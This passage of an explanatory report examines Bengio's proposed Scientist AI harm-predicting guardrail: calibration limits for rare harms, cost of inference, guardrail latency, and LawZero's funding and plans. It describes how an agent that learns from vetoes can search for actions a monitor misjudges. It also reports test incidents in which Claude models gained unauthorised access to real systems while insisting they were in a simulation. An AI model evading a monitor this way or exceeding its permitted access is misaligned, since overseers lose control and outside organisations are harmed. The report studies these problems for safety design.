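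Suppose a backup job succeeds on 90 percent of nights, and on one night in 10,000 a fault destroys both copies. An optimistic theory gives the correct success rate but a probability of disaster that is 100 times too low, while a pessimistic theory gives the correct probability of disaster but the wrong success rate.

| | Truth | Optimistic theory | Pessimistic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
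| The backup fails | 0.0999 | 0.099999 | 0.1999 |
| A fault destroys both copies | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Relative entropy from the truth, per night | 0 | 0.00036 | 0.037 |

The optimistic theory is about 100 times closer to the truth by this measure. If the two theories start out equally likely, the odds typically reach 1,000 to 1 in its favor after about 190 nights, whereas the first disaster happens after 27 years on average. The posterior therefore concentrates on the theory that is wrong about the harm. The pessimistic theory is also false, but if it stayed in the credible set, it would protect the server as effectively as the true theory would. However, its weight keeps falling, so any fixed α eventually excludes it.

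The remaining reply is to stop requiring complete theories. The oracle paper lists as an open problem a bound based on partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. One such story is "The second site erases old copies." It leaves out the rest of the company, and an administrator can check it in an afternoon by trying to restore an old directory. This reply seems the most promising of the three because it replaces an assumption about the whole world with many smaller ones that people can test. But nobody has proved such a bound, and a guardrail would still be exposed to any danger that no story covers.

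### Learning what an action causes

A predictor with accurate records may still draw the wrong conclusions from them, because correlations alone do not show what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a 2025 post, raises this objection and adds that more data cannot solve the problem unless the system acts or makes assumptions about causes. It also points out that reinforcement learning, which Bengio considers the most dangerous method, is the one that lets an AI system discover new causal relationships for itself.

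A guardrail's harm estimates can be calibrated on its data and still be wrong for the agent, because the data mostly show what happened when people acted. Suppose the logs record 100,000 deletions by administrators, 200 of which lost data. A predictor trained on these logs gives a similar deletion a risk of 0.002, and tests on further records from the same logs confirm the figure. But the administrators always looked for another copy first, and they never logged that step. If the agent deletes files without looking, the true risk might be 0.05, 25 times the estimate.

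A commenter on the post replies that the necessary assumptions are easy to find, since people are usually right when they say that one thing caused another. The post's author answers that a system relying on such statements only collects causal knowledge that people already have, so it is not a scientist. That knowledge is still very useful for a guardrail, because people have already explained many of the ways deleting files goes wrong.

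People or the scaffold can also act to gather information. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to do this for the current question, so it could run the deletion on a copy of the server and pass the result to the predictor. This would show whether a billing program stops working without the files, but not whether someone will need the records next year.

The paper also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governed some past event. The laws of physics meet this requirement. A supplier's policy on old copies may change next month, and a predictor that was right about the past can then be wrong about the deletion. The mechanism by which suppliers change their policies is presumably stable, but a company may have little data about it.

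### Testing for rare harms

The obvious way to check calibration is to collect many actions with the same estimate and count how many cause harm. This works well for a risk of 10 percent and badly for a risk of one in a million. Suppose $n$ independent trials produce no harm at all. If the true risk per trial is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

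$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials with no harm | 95 percent upper limit on the risk | Time needed at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 7 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 years |

A single harm during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same conclusion would take 4.7 million trials. The trials also have to be independent. If the three million actions consist of 1,000 kinds with 3,000 near-identical copies each, and the outcome is always the same within a kind, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials and the limit rises to 0.3 percent, 3,000 times as high. The result applies only to the mix of actions in the test, so a new agent or a new task could require another eight years of testing.

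Showing that an estimate is too low takes fewer trials, but it requires harm to occur. Suppose the predictor gives each action in a group a one-in-a-million risk of harm, but the true risk is ten in a million. In a million trials, developers would expect ten harms instead of the predicted one. If they reject the estimate after four or more harms, they would detect the error about 99 percent of the time, and they would reject a correct estimate about 2 percent of the time. Developers can run this test when the harm is lost files on test servers, but not when it is a disaster that kills thousands of people.

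Developers could instead test each step that leads to a disaster. Suppose data are lost only if the backup fails, the alarm fails to report it and the disk then breaks before anyone notices. If 300 trials of each step produce no failure, the upper limit on each failure's probability is 1 percent, and multiplying the three gives a limit of one in a million for data loss. The multiplication is valid only if each limit still holds after the earlier steps have failed. If a power cut on one day in 10,000 disables all three at once, the risk on a given day is at least 100 times the calculated limit. Testing the steps separately would not reveal this, so the estimate still depends on a correct theory of how the steps are connected.

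### When an agent searches among the estimates

Developers can learn more quickly by testing the predictor on actions they already know to be dangerous. Suppose it wrongly passes 1 percent of them. As with repeated proposals after a veto, the chances of a mistake add up. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 dangerous proposals passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

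To keep the probability of missing at least one of 100 dangerous proposals below 1 percent, the predictor could miss at most about one dangerous action in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 dangerous test actions without a miss, by the calculation for rare harms.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent proposes 100 wordings of the same command and the predictor treats them all alike, the chance that one passes stays at 1 percent. If each proposal tests a different weakness and the errors never coincide, the chance rises to 100 percent. An agent that learns from each veto is more likely to get a proposal through than one that proposes at random, because it can avoid whatever led to earlier vetoes.

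The agent's search also causes the predictor to underestimate, on average, the risk of the actions that pass. Suppose every proposal has a true risk of 0.05, and the predictor's log-odds vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of one. Among 100 independent estimates, the lowest is typically 2.5 standard deviations below the correct value. That is an estimated risk of about 0.004, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action.

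Perfect calibration on average does not prevent this kind of selection. Suppose the predictor gives 10,000 possible commands a risk of 0.005 each, and exactly 50 of them would destroy data. The estimates are perfectly calibrated, and an agent that picked a command at random would cause harm once in 200 times. But the agent has been asked to free disk space, and commands that destroy real data often free the most. If the 100 commands that free the most space include all 50 harmful ones, an agent that picks one of those 100 at random causes harm half the time, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

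The exact posterior could account for this if the predictor had information on how much space each command frees and how the agent chose it. To test whether a trained predictor accounts for it, developers would have to check calibration separately on the actions that agents choose, and repeat the check whenever they change the agent.

The exploding-bandit experiment shows how a good overall score can hide the problem. In a separate test without vetoes or deaths, Bengio and colleagues counted how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees, even though the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. The overall rate was high because the estimates were cautious enough for less dangerous actions, where errors matter less.

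### What recent measurements show

Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated probability, compare the average probability in each group with the fraction of its predictions that came true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 20 percentage points on average.

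Calibration error is too coarse a measure for small risks. If a predictor assigns a risk of 0.001 to each of 1,000 actions and ten of them cause harm, it has underestimated the risk tenfold, but the calibration error is only 0.009. If the predictions are sorted into ten groups of equal width, the lowest group runs from 0 to 0.1, so it mixes actions that a threshold of 0.01 would allow with actions that the threshold would block.

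#### Guardrail classifiers under changed conditions

Calibration can get much worse when the cases differ from those used in training. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) studied three guardrail models that decide whether a text is harmful, and trained other models to estimate the probability that each decision was correct. The data came from 13 collections of harmful requests, manipulated prompts and harmless texts. Each training run left out one collection, which then served as the test, to imitate the change from development to real use.

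The best of these estimators had a calibration error of 0.206, compared with 0.307 to 0.417 from assuming that every decision was correct. An error of 0.206 is still far too large for a guardrail that compares probabilities with 0.01. The guardrails missed 46 to 59 percent of the texts they should have flagged, averaged over the collections, and wrongly flagged 6 to 10 percent of the others.

The estimates were more useful for ranking. The same estimator gave a correct decision a higher score than an incorrect one about 78 percent of the time. Faulkner and colleagues could accept the highest-scoring 24 to 36 percent of decisions with an error rate of at most 10 percent. They therefore recommend using the scores to choose which decisions need a second look, rather than as estimates of accuracy. A predictive guardrail could likewise use a poorly calibrated predictor to select actions for human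 review, but not to guarantee that the risk of an allowed action is below C.

Training a classifier on a narrow subject can greatly improve its results on that subject. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) trained a small classifier to tell legitimate questions about Chinese law from attempts to get harmful help. On 607 new prompts from the same field, it had 98.85 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.0112. It wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless prompts, compared with 85 before the training. However, the specialized training lowered its accuracy on a broader safety test of 2,100 questions from 60.33 to 56.81 percent. Mixing general examples back into the training raised accuracy on that test to between 64 and 65 percent.

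Even within the field, an agent could get a harmful prompt past the classifier by trying many. Chen's figures imply that the classifier missed six of 369 harmful prompts, or 1.6 percent. If its errors were independent, an agent that tried 100 different harmful prompts would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one through. The average calibration error is also slightly larger than a veto threshold of 0.01, and 607 prompts were too few to test estimates of risks far below that.

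#### Language models on hard and easy questions

In early 2025, language models had low accuracy and poor calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 3,000 difficult questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. The leading models now excel at complex mathematics, coding and science, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, but higher accuracy does not by itself mean better calibration. For example, a model that answers 75% of questions correctly and always claims to be certain is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

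Strong models can still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test Google announced, consists of 544 elementary prompts with text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test measures whether a model solves such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. Leading models made significant progress on it in the six months before its release, but Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

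A guardrail needs to be consistent as well as calibrated, because an agent can submit the same dangerous action in several forms and the guardrail has to recognise the danger in each one. The guardrail's accuracy on a single try would show only how often it succeeds when the agent can submit an action once.

#### Agents' actions

An agent's results on the same task can vary from one run to the next. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), five models each attempted the same web-programming tasks three times. On average, a model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 48.6 percent of the tasks. Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 had similar average success rates, 57.6 and 56.7 percent, but Qwen succeeded all three times on 38.6 percent of the tasks and Kimi on only 20 percent.

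Some of this variation comes from the evaluation, and failing at a task is different from causing harm. Still, the result suggests that a predictor can be much less certain about a whole task than about one command. Whether an agent will damage the server while cleaning it up depends on choices the agent has not yet made. Once the guardrail sees a specific delete command, only the command's effects remain uncertain. This is a good reason to check individual actions, though a separate limit must cover the risk from long sequences of actions.

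A predictive guardrail needs calibrated estimates of the probability that a particular action will cause a particular harm, and none of these studies measured that calibration. Developers could measure it directly for ordinary risks. They could have agents propose commands on disposable copies of a server, record the predictor's estimate for each command, run them all and count how many cause the predicted harm. About 1,500 independent commands with an estimate of 1 percent would be enough to show whether the true rate is roughly between 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

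## The cost of computation

A guardrail has to compute its estimates before the agent's next step. To compute them exactly, it would have to apply Bayes' rule to every theory. The exploding-bandit experiment had ten yes-or-no features and therefore 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories, which any laptop can handle. With 50 features there would be about 10¹⁵ theories, and a computer that processed a billion a second would need 13 days for one update. With 100 features it would need about 40 trillion years.

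An exact answer can sometimes be computed even when there are many theories. If each observation depended on only one feature, 50 small calculations could replace the 10¹⁵. But each reward in the bandit reflects several features, so the evidence about one feature depends on the others.

Nobody can list the theories of the real world. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define a theory as a causal model that gives, for every statement, a rule for how its truth depends on other statements. The full list of rules would be too long to write out, so they treat a theory as a program that produces the rule for any given statement. They call the exact posterior an "idealized intractable target" and leave it to future work to measure how far a real system falls short of it.

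### Training costs and decision costs

A guardrail's computing costs come from training the predictor once per version and answering a query for every action. Amortized inference raises the training cost to make each answer cheaper. Suppose calculating each answer from scratch costs $1, while a trained network costs $10 million to produce and then a tenth of a cent per answer. The network becomes cheaper overall after about 10 million queries. A company with 1,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would reach that point in about ten days.

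The trained network is faster but less exact. Running a fresh calculation for longer usually brings it closer to the right answer, but the network gives the same quick answer however much is at stake. It also contains no information from after its training. If the backup supplier changes its policy a week later, the scaffold must put that change in the context for the predictor to use it.

### Training a network to produce theories

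Generative flow networks, which the 2025 design would use for its world model, are one way to amortize the search for theories. The network writes a theory one symbol at a time, and training adjusts the probability $G(\tau)$ that it writes theory τ. One common version of the training minimizes

$$\Big(\log Z + \log G(\tau) - \log\big[P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is one extra number that the system learns along with the network. If this error is zero for every theory, $G(\tau)$ is exactly the posterior and $Z$ is the total of $P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)$ over all theories. The system therefore never has to add up that total. It only has to score the theories that it tries.

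In the first server example, the products of prior and evidence were 0.09 for the duplicate theory and 0.06 for the only-copy theory. Suppose the network initially writes these theories with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and $Z$ is already 0.15. Then $Z \times G$ is 0.135 for the duplicate theory, which is too high, and 0.015 for the only-copy theory, which is too low. Training moves the probabilities towards 0.6 and 0.4, the correct posteriors.

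The same formula shows how the method can fail. If the network always writes the duplicate theory and has learned a $Z$ of 0.09, its error on every theory it tries is zero, because 0.09 × 1 equals 0.09. Yet it has missed 40 percent of the posterior. Developers can make the network explore more widely during training, but they cannot tell from a low error on the theories it has tried whether it has missed others.

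Deleu and colleagues used these networks in 2022 to sample causal graphs, which show which variables influence which. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ such graphs. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with the same kind of objective to sample hidden text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer, in proportion to its posterior probability. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues cite both lines of work, and several later papers on language models, as signs that amortized inference is feasible. But a complete theory has to explain the whole dataset, not just one answer as a chain of reasoning does. The paper also suggests combining amortized inference with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples.

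### Sampling a rare harm

The simplest Monte Carlo method draws many possible situations from the posterior and counts how many end in harm. If the true probability is $p$, the typical relative error after $n$ independent samples is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. For a probability of 0.0001 and an error of 10 percent, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} = 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{1-p}{0.01\,p} \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

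If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, a million samples contain about 100 harms, give or take ten. Estimating that probability to within 10 percent, 95 percent of the time, takes about 3.8 million samples. If each sample took a tenth of a second, a million samples would take one processor about 28 hours.

A guardrail often needs much less precision, because it only has to determine whether the risk is above or below the veto threshold C. If C is 0.01, 300 samples without harm are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below C, and an action with a true risk of 0.0001 would pass this test 97 percent of the time. If C is 0.0001, the same test takes 30,000 samples, and even an action with a tenth of the permitted risk would fail about a quarter of the time.

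Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Let $P(z)$ be the posterior probability of situation $z$, $h(z)$ the probability of harm in it, and $q(z)$ the probability with which the system draws it. Then

$$P(H \mid x) = \sum_z P(z)\,h(z) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(z_k)}{q(z_k)}\,h(z_k), \qquad z_k \text{ drawn from } q.$$

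Suppose deleting a directory does harm only if the directory holds the last copy of an encryption key, and the probability of that is 0.0001. If $q$ draws this situation half the time, each such draw counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the other draws count for zero. The average is still 0.0001, but 100 samples from $q$ give the same precision as a million samples drawn with the original probabilities.

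This works because a person or a trained network had already identified where the risk lies. Suppose the directory might also hold the only signed copy of a contract, again with probability 0.0001, and $q$ draws this situation only once in a million samples. The true risk is then 0.0002. In 9,999 runs out of 10,000, none of the 100 samples includes the contract, and the estimate is about 0.0001. The samples agree closely with one another, so the estimate looks reliable. In the remaining run, the contract receives a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate to about 1. The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every run gives about half the true risk. If $q$ drew the key just as rarely, nearly every run would give zero.

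In the 2026 design, the Explainer chooses which statements to consider, and the predictor samples whether they are true. The Explainer might well propose "this directory holds the last copy of the key", but if that has a probability of 0.0001, the predictor would sample "true" only once in 10,000 times on average. Choosing good statements alone therefore does not solve the problem of rare harms. The system can avoid sampling for a single statement by computing the harm probability both if it is true and if it is false, then weighting each result by the probability of that case. But 20 statements have about a million combinations of true and false, so the system would again need something like importance sampling.

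Drawing more samples doesn't correct an error in $P(z)$. If the predictor assigns the lost key a probability of 0.0001 and the exact posterior is 0.001, more samples only give a more precise estimate based on the wrong probability.

### Searching for the most pessimistic theory

The cautious estimate is harder to compute than the average. In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues note that finding the credible set is far harder than estimating the posterior, whether a system uses a trained network or random sampling. One reason is that the cautious estimate is a maximum, so a single improbable theory can determine it. Suppose α is small enough to admit a theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁷ that gives the deletion a harm probability of 0.9. Missing this theory changes the average by less than 10⁻⁷ but may lower the cautious estimate from 0.9 to 0.001. A system that sampled theories from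 the posterior would need about 30 million samples for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for cautious theories directly, for example by sampling at a low "temperature", which raises each theory's score to a power so that the highest-scoring theories are picked more often. In the earlier example with four theories about one directory, the scores (posterior times harm probability) were 0.0007, 0.005, 0.024 and 0.009. Sampling in proportion to these scores picks the partial-copy theory, which scored 0.024, about 62 percent of the time. Raising the scores to the fourth power increases this to 98 percent. To keep the search from settling on the first good theory it finds, the system can start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. Researchers have used this technique for decades on other hard search problems.

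This search finds the theory with the largest product, but the cautious estimate uses the highest harm probability in the credible set, which may be the lost-key theory's 0.9. To find it, the search would have to score theories by harm probability alone and check that each is plausible enough to belong to the set. If the search misses the highest harm probability, it always underestimates the risk, so the guardrail may allow an action it should veto. One plausible theory with a harm probability above C justifies a veto, but allowing an action requires confidence that no such theory exists.

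Partial theories, which are short descriptions of what could go wrong, would avoid some of this work. Suppose five partial theories about a deletion contribute 0.004 in total to the estimated risk. Overlap between them is harmless, because it only makes this total too high. When C is 0.01, the deletion is safe enough if everything the theories leave out contributes less than 0.006. Estimating a probability and a risk for each theory might take only ten queries, but there is no way to calculate from them how much the omitted possibilities contribute.

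### Delay over thousands of actions

Recent guardrail models give some idea of how long each check would take. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) compares a model that gives its verdict directly, one that first writes out its reasoning, and the paper's own model, CoLaGuard, which replaces the written reasoning with six internal steps. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) makes a similar comparison for guardrails that receive a list of rules with each text. The table also shows the total delay for an agent that takes 5,000 actions and waits for each check.

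| How the model decides | Source | Time per check | Delay over 5,000 actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly (Llama Guard 3) | Sai and colleagues | 0.11 s | 9 minutes | 75.6 |
| Internal steps (CoLaGuard) | Sai and colleagues | 0.34 s | 29 minutes | 83.8 |
| Written reasoning (GuardReasoner) | Sai and colleagues | 4.41 s | 6.1 hours | 83.8 |
| Directly (DynaGuard-4B) | Li and colleagues | 0.23 s | 19 minutes | 70.2 |
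| Internal steps (LPG-4B) | Li and colleagues | 0.75 s | 62 minutes | 84.5 |
| Written reasoning (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | Li and colleagues | 8.38 s | 11.6 hours | 71.1 |

The scores in the first three rows are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The others are percentages of correct verdicts. The two groups used different processors and tests, so results can be compared only within each group. Training on similar data also accounts for much of LPG's large lead. On the harder of LPG's two tests, a baseline that reasoned in writing scored 0.9 points higher than LPG but took almost five times as long.

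CoLaGuard and LPG are examples of amortization. Their developers train a model on written reasoning and then teach it to reach the same verdicts without writing the reasoning out. People can then no longer read the reasons for a verdict, which Sai and colleagues acknowledge may make biases harder to detect. Losing those reasons would also remove a safeguard that the 2026 design relies on. LPG keeps a small part of this safeguard by naming the rules that a text breaks.

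A guardrail that gives fast verdicts may also give too little weight to what people asked it to prevent. Li and colleagues took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the list and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. The verdict changed for 82 percent of the texts with a Qwen model that reasons in writing, 64 percent with a counterpart that answers directly, and 36 percent with the specialized guardrail DynaGuard-8B. A guardrail that behaved like this would often give the same verdict when a change in the wording of H should have altered it.

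These models all judge text rather than predict what a command will do to a server. The full 2026 design would probably be slower, because it averages over many explanations. If each explanation took as long as GuardReasoner's written reasoning, 100 of them would take 7 minutes of processor time per action, or 25 days for 5,000 actions. The relative threshold also needs an estimate for abstaining, which could double these times. Running the 100 explanations on separate processors would cut the delay to about 4 seconds per action but would not reduce the total computation.

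### A cheap screen before a slow check

Most of an agent's actions are routine, so a scaffold can save time by screening every action with a fast check and sending only the doubtful ones to a slow check. If the fast check takes time $t_1$, the slow check takes $t_2$, and a fraction $f$ of actions goes to the slow check, the average time per action is $t_1 + f\,t_2$. With Llama Guard 3 as the fast check, GuardReasoner as the slow check, and 5 percent of actions sent to GuardReasoner, the average would be 0.33 seconds, compared with 4.41 seconds if GuardReasoner checked every action.

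The saving disappears unless the screen is much faster than the slow check. In a live test, Chen used a simple classifier to settle 123 of 130 prompts and sent the other seven to a larger model. This took 41.6 milliseconds per prompt on average, which was slower than using the larger model alone, at 21.8 milliseconds on a faster processor.

The whole system misses at least as many dangerous actions as its screen wrongly clears. Suppose the screen clears 2 percent of dangerous actions and the slow check misses 1 percent of those it receives. The system then misses about 3 percent, and more computation in the slow check cannot reduce that below 2 percent. An agent that learns from vetoes would also come to favour actions that the screen clears.

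The screen's tuning is therefore important. Chen's screen passes a prompt on when neither verdict reaches 70 percent confidence, and the method for choosing this limit puts an extra penalty on false alarms. That suits a service that doesn't want to turn away legitimate legal questions. A harm guardrail would instead need an extra penalty on missed harms, and a screen that clears an action only when its estimated risk is far below C. Ordinary code could screen some commands, such as listing the files in a directory, without any prediction.

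### Whether more computation makes the estimates safer

Bengio expects a predictor's estimates to become safer with more computation because they get closer to the exact posterior. This would be an important advantage over agents trained for reward, which may find better ways to exploit a badly chosen goal when they search harder. A predictor that trains longer on a fixed dataset has no incentive to do this. More training should help if the network underestimates a risk only because it approximates the posterior badly.

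However, getting closer to the posterior is safer only if the posterior reflects the danger. In the example of the supplier that erases old copies after 90 days, the true risk of the deletion is 0.9, but with too little data the exact posterior risk is 0.0055. A poorly trained predictor might happen to output 0.03, and with C at 0.01 the guardrail would block the deletion. Further training would lower the output to 0.0055, and the guardrail would then allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues note that even the error rate measured against the ideal predictor need not fall steadily as computation grows, and their result describes only its eventual level.

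Evidence from existing guardrails is mixed on whether more computation improves performance. CoLaGuard's score rose from 80.9 with no internal steps to 83.8 with six. On the harder of its two tests, LPG's accuracy rose from 68.1 percent with no internal steps to 72.2 percent with ten, and to at most 73.5 percent with more. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, GuardReasoner-8B was right 60 percent of the time and DynaGuard-4B 70 percent, although GuardReasoner took 17 times as long. GuardReasoner's developers had not trained it to follow rules that users supply, and the extra time did not make up for that.

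The agent can also use more computation. In the earlier example, an agent had 100 proposals with a true risk of 0.05 each, and random errors brought the lowest estimate down to about 0.004. Suppose the agent generates 10,000 proposals instead and the predictor's errors are half as large. The lowest estimate is still about 0.008, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 allows that action. If the errors came from sampling, halving them would have taken four times as many samples per proposal. More computation therefore makes the guardrail safer if the agent's search stays the same, but it may not be enough if the search also grows.

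### Whether the guardrail must match the agent

According to TRT World, Bengio said when he launched LawZero that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A less capable guardrail may miss dangers that only an expert would notice. For example, if the agent writes a clean-up script that breaks an obscure dependency between two databases, a predictor that does not understand databases as well as the agent may miss the problem.

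But a guardrail may not need to match the agent in every respect. Checking a proposed script can be easier than writing it, just as checking a puzzle's solution is easier than finding it. A weaker predictor can also be safe if it recognises when it does not understand an action, because its estimate of the risk would then stay high and the guardrail would block the script. The company would lose some useful work, but the risk would not increase. A weaker predictor is dangerous when it is confidently wrong, and predictors are most likely to be overconfident about cases unlike those they have seen. Bengio's requirement is a sensible precaution until someone can show that a weaker predictor reliably recognises its own limits.

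Even a guardrail trained as much as the agent may be less able to assess an action if it has less time to evaluate it. For example, an agent may spend an hour planning a script that the guardrail has a third of a second to check. To match the agent, the guardrail might need as much time to evaluate the riskiest actions as the agent took to plan them.

If the requirement holds, training becomes very expensive. Under the 2026 design, developers cannot start from an existing language model, because the predictor may learn only from data that separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor could in principle match a language model's predictive power with the same architecture, data and computation, but they have not tested this. Even if they are right, a company that trains a leading agent and a guardrail to match it would pay for two training runs of similar size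 instead of one.

The actual amount of computation could be higher. A model must first rewrite the whole training corpus. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about three times as much computation per word as running it. If the rewriting model is a tenth of the predictor's size and writes about as many words as it reads, it would add about 7 percent to the computation needed to train the predictor. Learning the hidden truth of claims could add much more. If the predictor had to evaluate five statements separately for every record instead of one, training would take about five times as much computation. The Explainer also needs training, and each more capable generation of agents might require a new predictor.

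Several companies could split the cost of one predictor, and a guardrail for a simple office agent would not have to match the best agent. Developers could save most of the cost by fine-tuning an existing model, as Bengio's short-term plan proposes, but that model would already have learned to imitate people. TRT World reported that LawZero, which started with $30 million, would first demonstrate the method with open-source models, and that Bengio hoped this would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

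## What has been built and whether developers would adopt it

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) for LawZero, which plans to spend it on researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit reported the full sum as secured, but "up to" means LawZero could receive less. The chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July, though LawZero (2026) did not say how much.

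This is a lot of money for safety research but not for training a leading model. According to a summary of Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, LawZero has about $35 million in philanthropic funding, and a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. If it cost $2 billion, the philanthropic and government money together would cover about 12 percent. In an October article for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero has a plan to secure "billions more".

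### What exists in December 2026

LawZero has published the theory of the guardrail but apparently no working version. Its research page lists no prototype, and the one experimental study there does not test a guardrail. No one appears to have published a comparison between a LawZero predictor and the monitors that companies already use. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

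Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the organisation had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year. Its managers had not decided what the final product would be. Their immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Later they might build the method into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer, or train a new model.

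A company that wants to protect its server with a Scientist AI guardrail currently has nothing to install or test. LawZero may have unpublished prototypes, and the lack of results is not evidence that the method fails.

### First a monitor, then an agent

Bengio told Wiblin that he should have better explained how a predictor without goals is useful when people want agents. His plan is to first improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust, then use the same principles to build a safer agent. This agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose an action based on those estimates.

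The server example shows why this question cannot replace the veto. Suppose that the agent has three ways to free disk space and, for simplicity, that the chance of success is independent of the chance of data loss.

| Action | Frees enough space | Loses data | Frees enough space without losing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unused directory | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Delete old installation files | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
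| Compress the logs | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.80 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest number in the last column deletes the installation files, even though the risk of losing data is 0.05 and the veto threshold is 0.01. It does so because the combined question counts a failed clean-up and a permanent loss of data as equally bad. If the veto threshold is also applied, the agent compresses the logs instead.

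Critics can fairly object that a system like this is an agent, even if its predictor is not. Bengio agrees and intends it to be one. He hopes the advantage will be a written goal that people can read and change. The agent would still search for actions with high estimated success and low estimated risk, so it would tend to find actions that the predictor misjudges. Bengio says the mathematics behind the predictor can be reused, with some changes to the training, to give the agent similar guarantees. He has not yet published that argument, and he and his colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work.

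The first step is also open to the objection, because a guardrail around an existing agent does not change the agent's goals. It only limits which proposed actions the agent can carry out.

### How the guardrail would differ from today's monitors

Developers already use several kinds of monitor. Small classifiers block requests or actions that resemble known misuse. Larger language models read an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. Some monitors run in real time and can stop an action, while others review the records afterwards.

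In the April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that existing monitors are too weak to hold back very capable agents for long. A company could use a leading agent as the monitor instead, but then the monitor might deceive people too. Bengio compared this to a prison where the guard, who holds the keys, is as deceptive as the prisoner.

| | Small classifier | Language model as monitor | Proposed harm predictor |
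|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless cases | Imitation of human text, then rewards for answers that raters prefer | Fixed data that separate facts from claims, with no reward for the effects of its answers |
| Output | A category or a score | A verdict, often with reasons | The probability of a stated harm if the action runs |
| Grounds for trust | Error rates in tests | Error rates in tests | Error rates in tests, plus theorems whose assumptions nobody has confirmed for a trained system |

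Companies could easily copy the output by asking the language model they already use as a monitor for the probability of H and comparing its answer with C. The training and the theorems' guarantees would be harder to copy, and LawZero's first product may lack them too if it relies on an existing model. The safety theorem covers only goals that arise within a predictor trained under the paper's conditions, so buyers can't assume that it covers a tool with the same name.

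LawZero also wants to give the predictor more than the proposed action. Iulian Serban, LawZero's head of research and development, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the system will analyse the actions, responses and history of other AI systems. The history matters most when an agent has worked for hours and its latest action looks routine by itself.

### Agents that took the real world for a simulation

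In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is standard in such tests.

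One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic edited the evidence and reran the model from various points in the record. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

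Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from its tools, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during its task. This supports having a separate system judge each action. It also suggests that companies could get some of the benefit now, without a new kind of training, by giving the evidence to a model that has not worked on the task.

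#### A worked illustration

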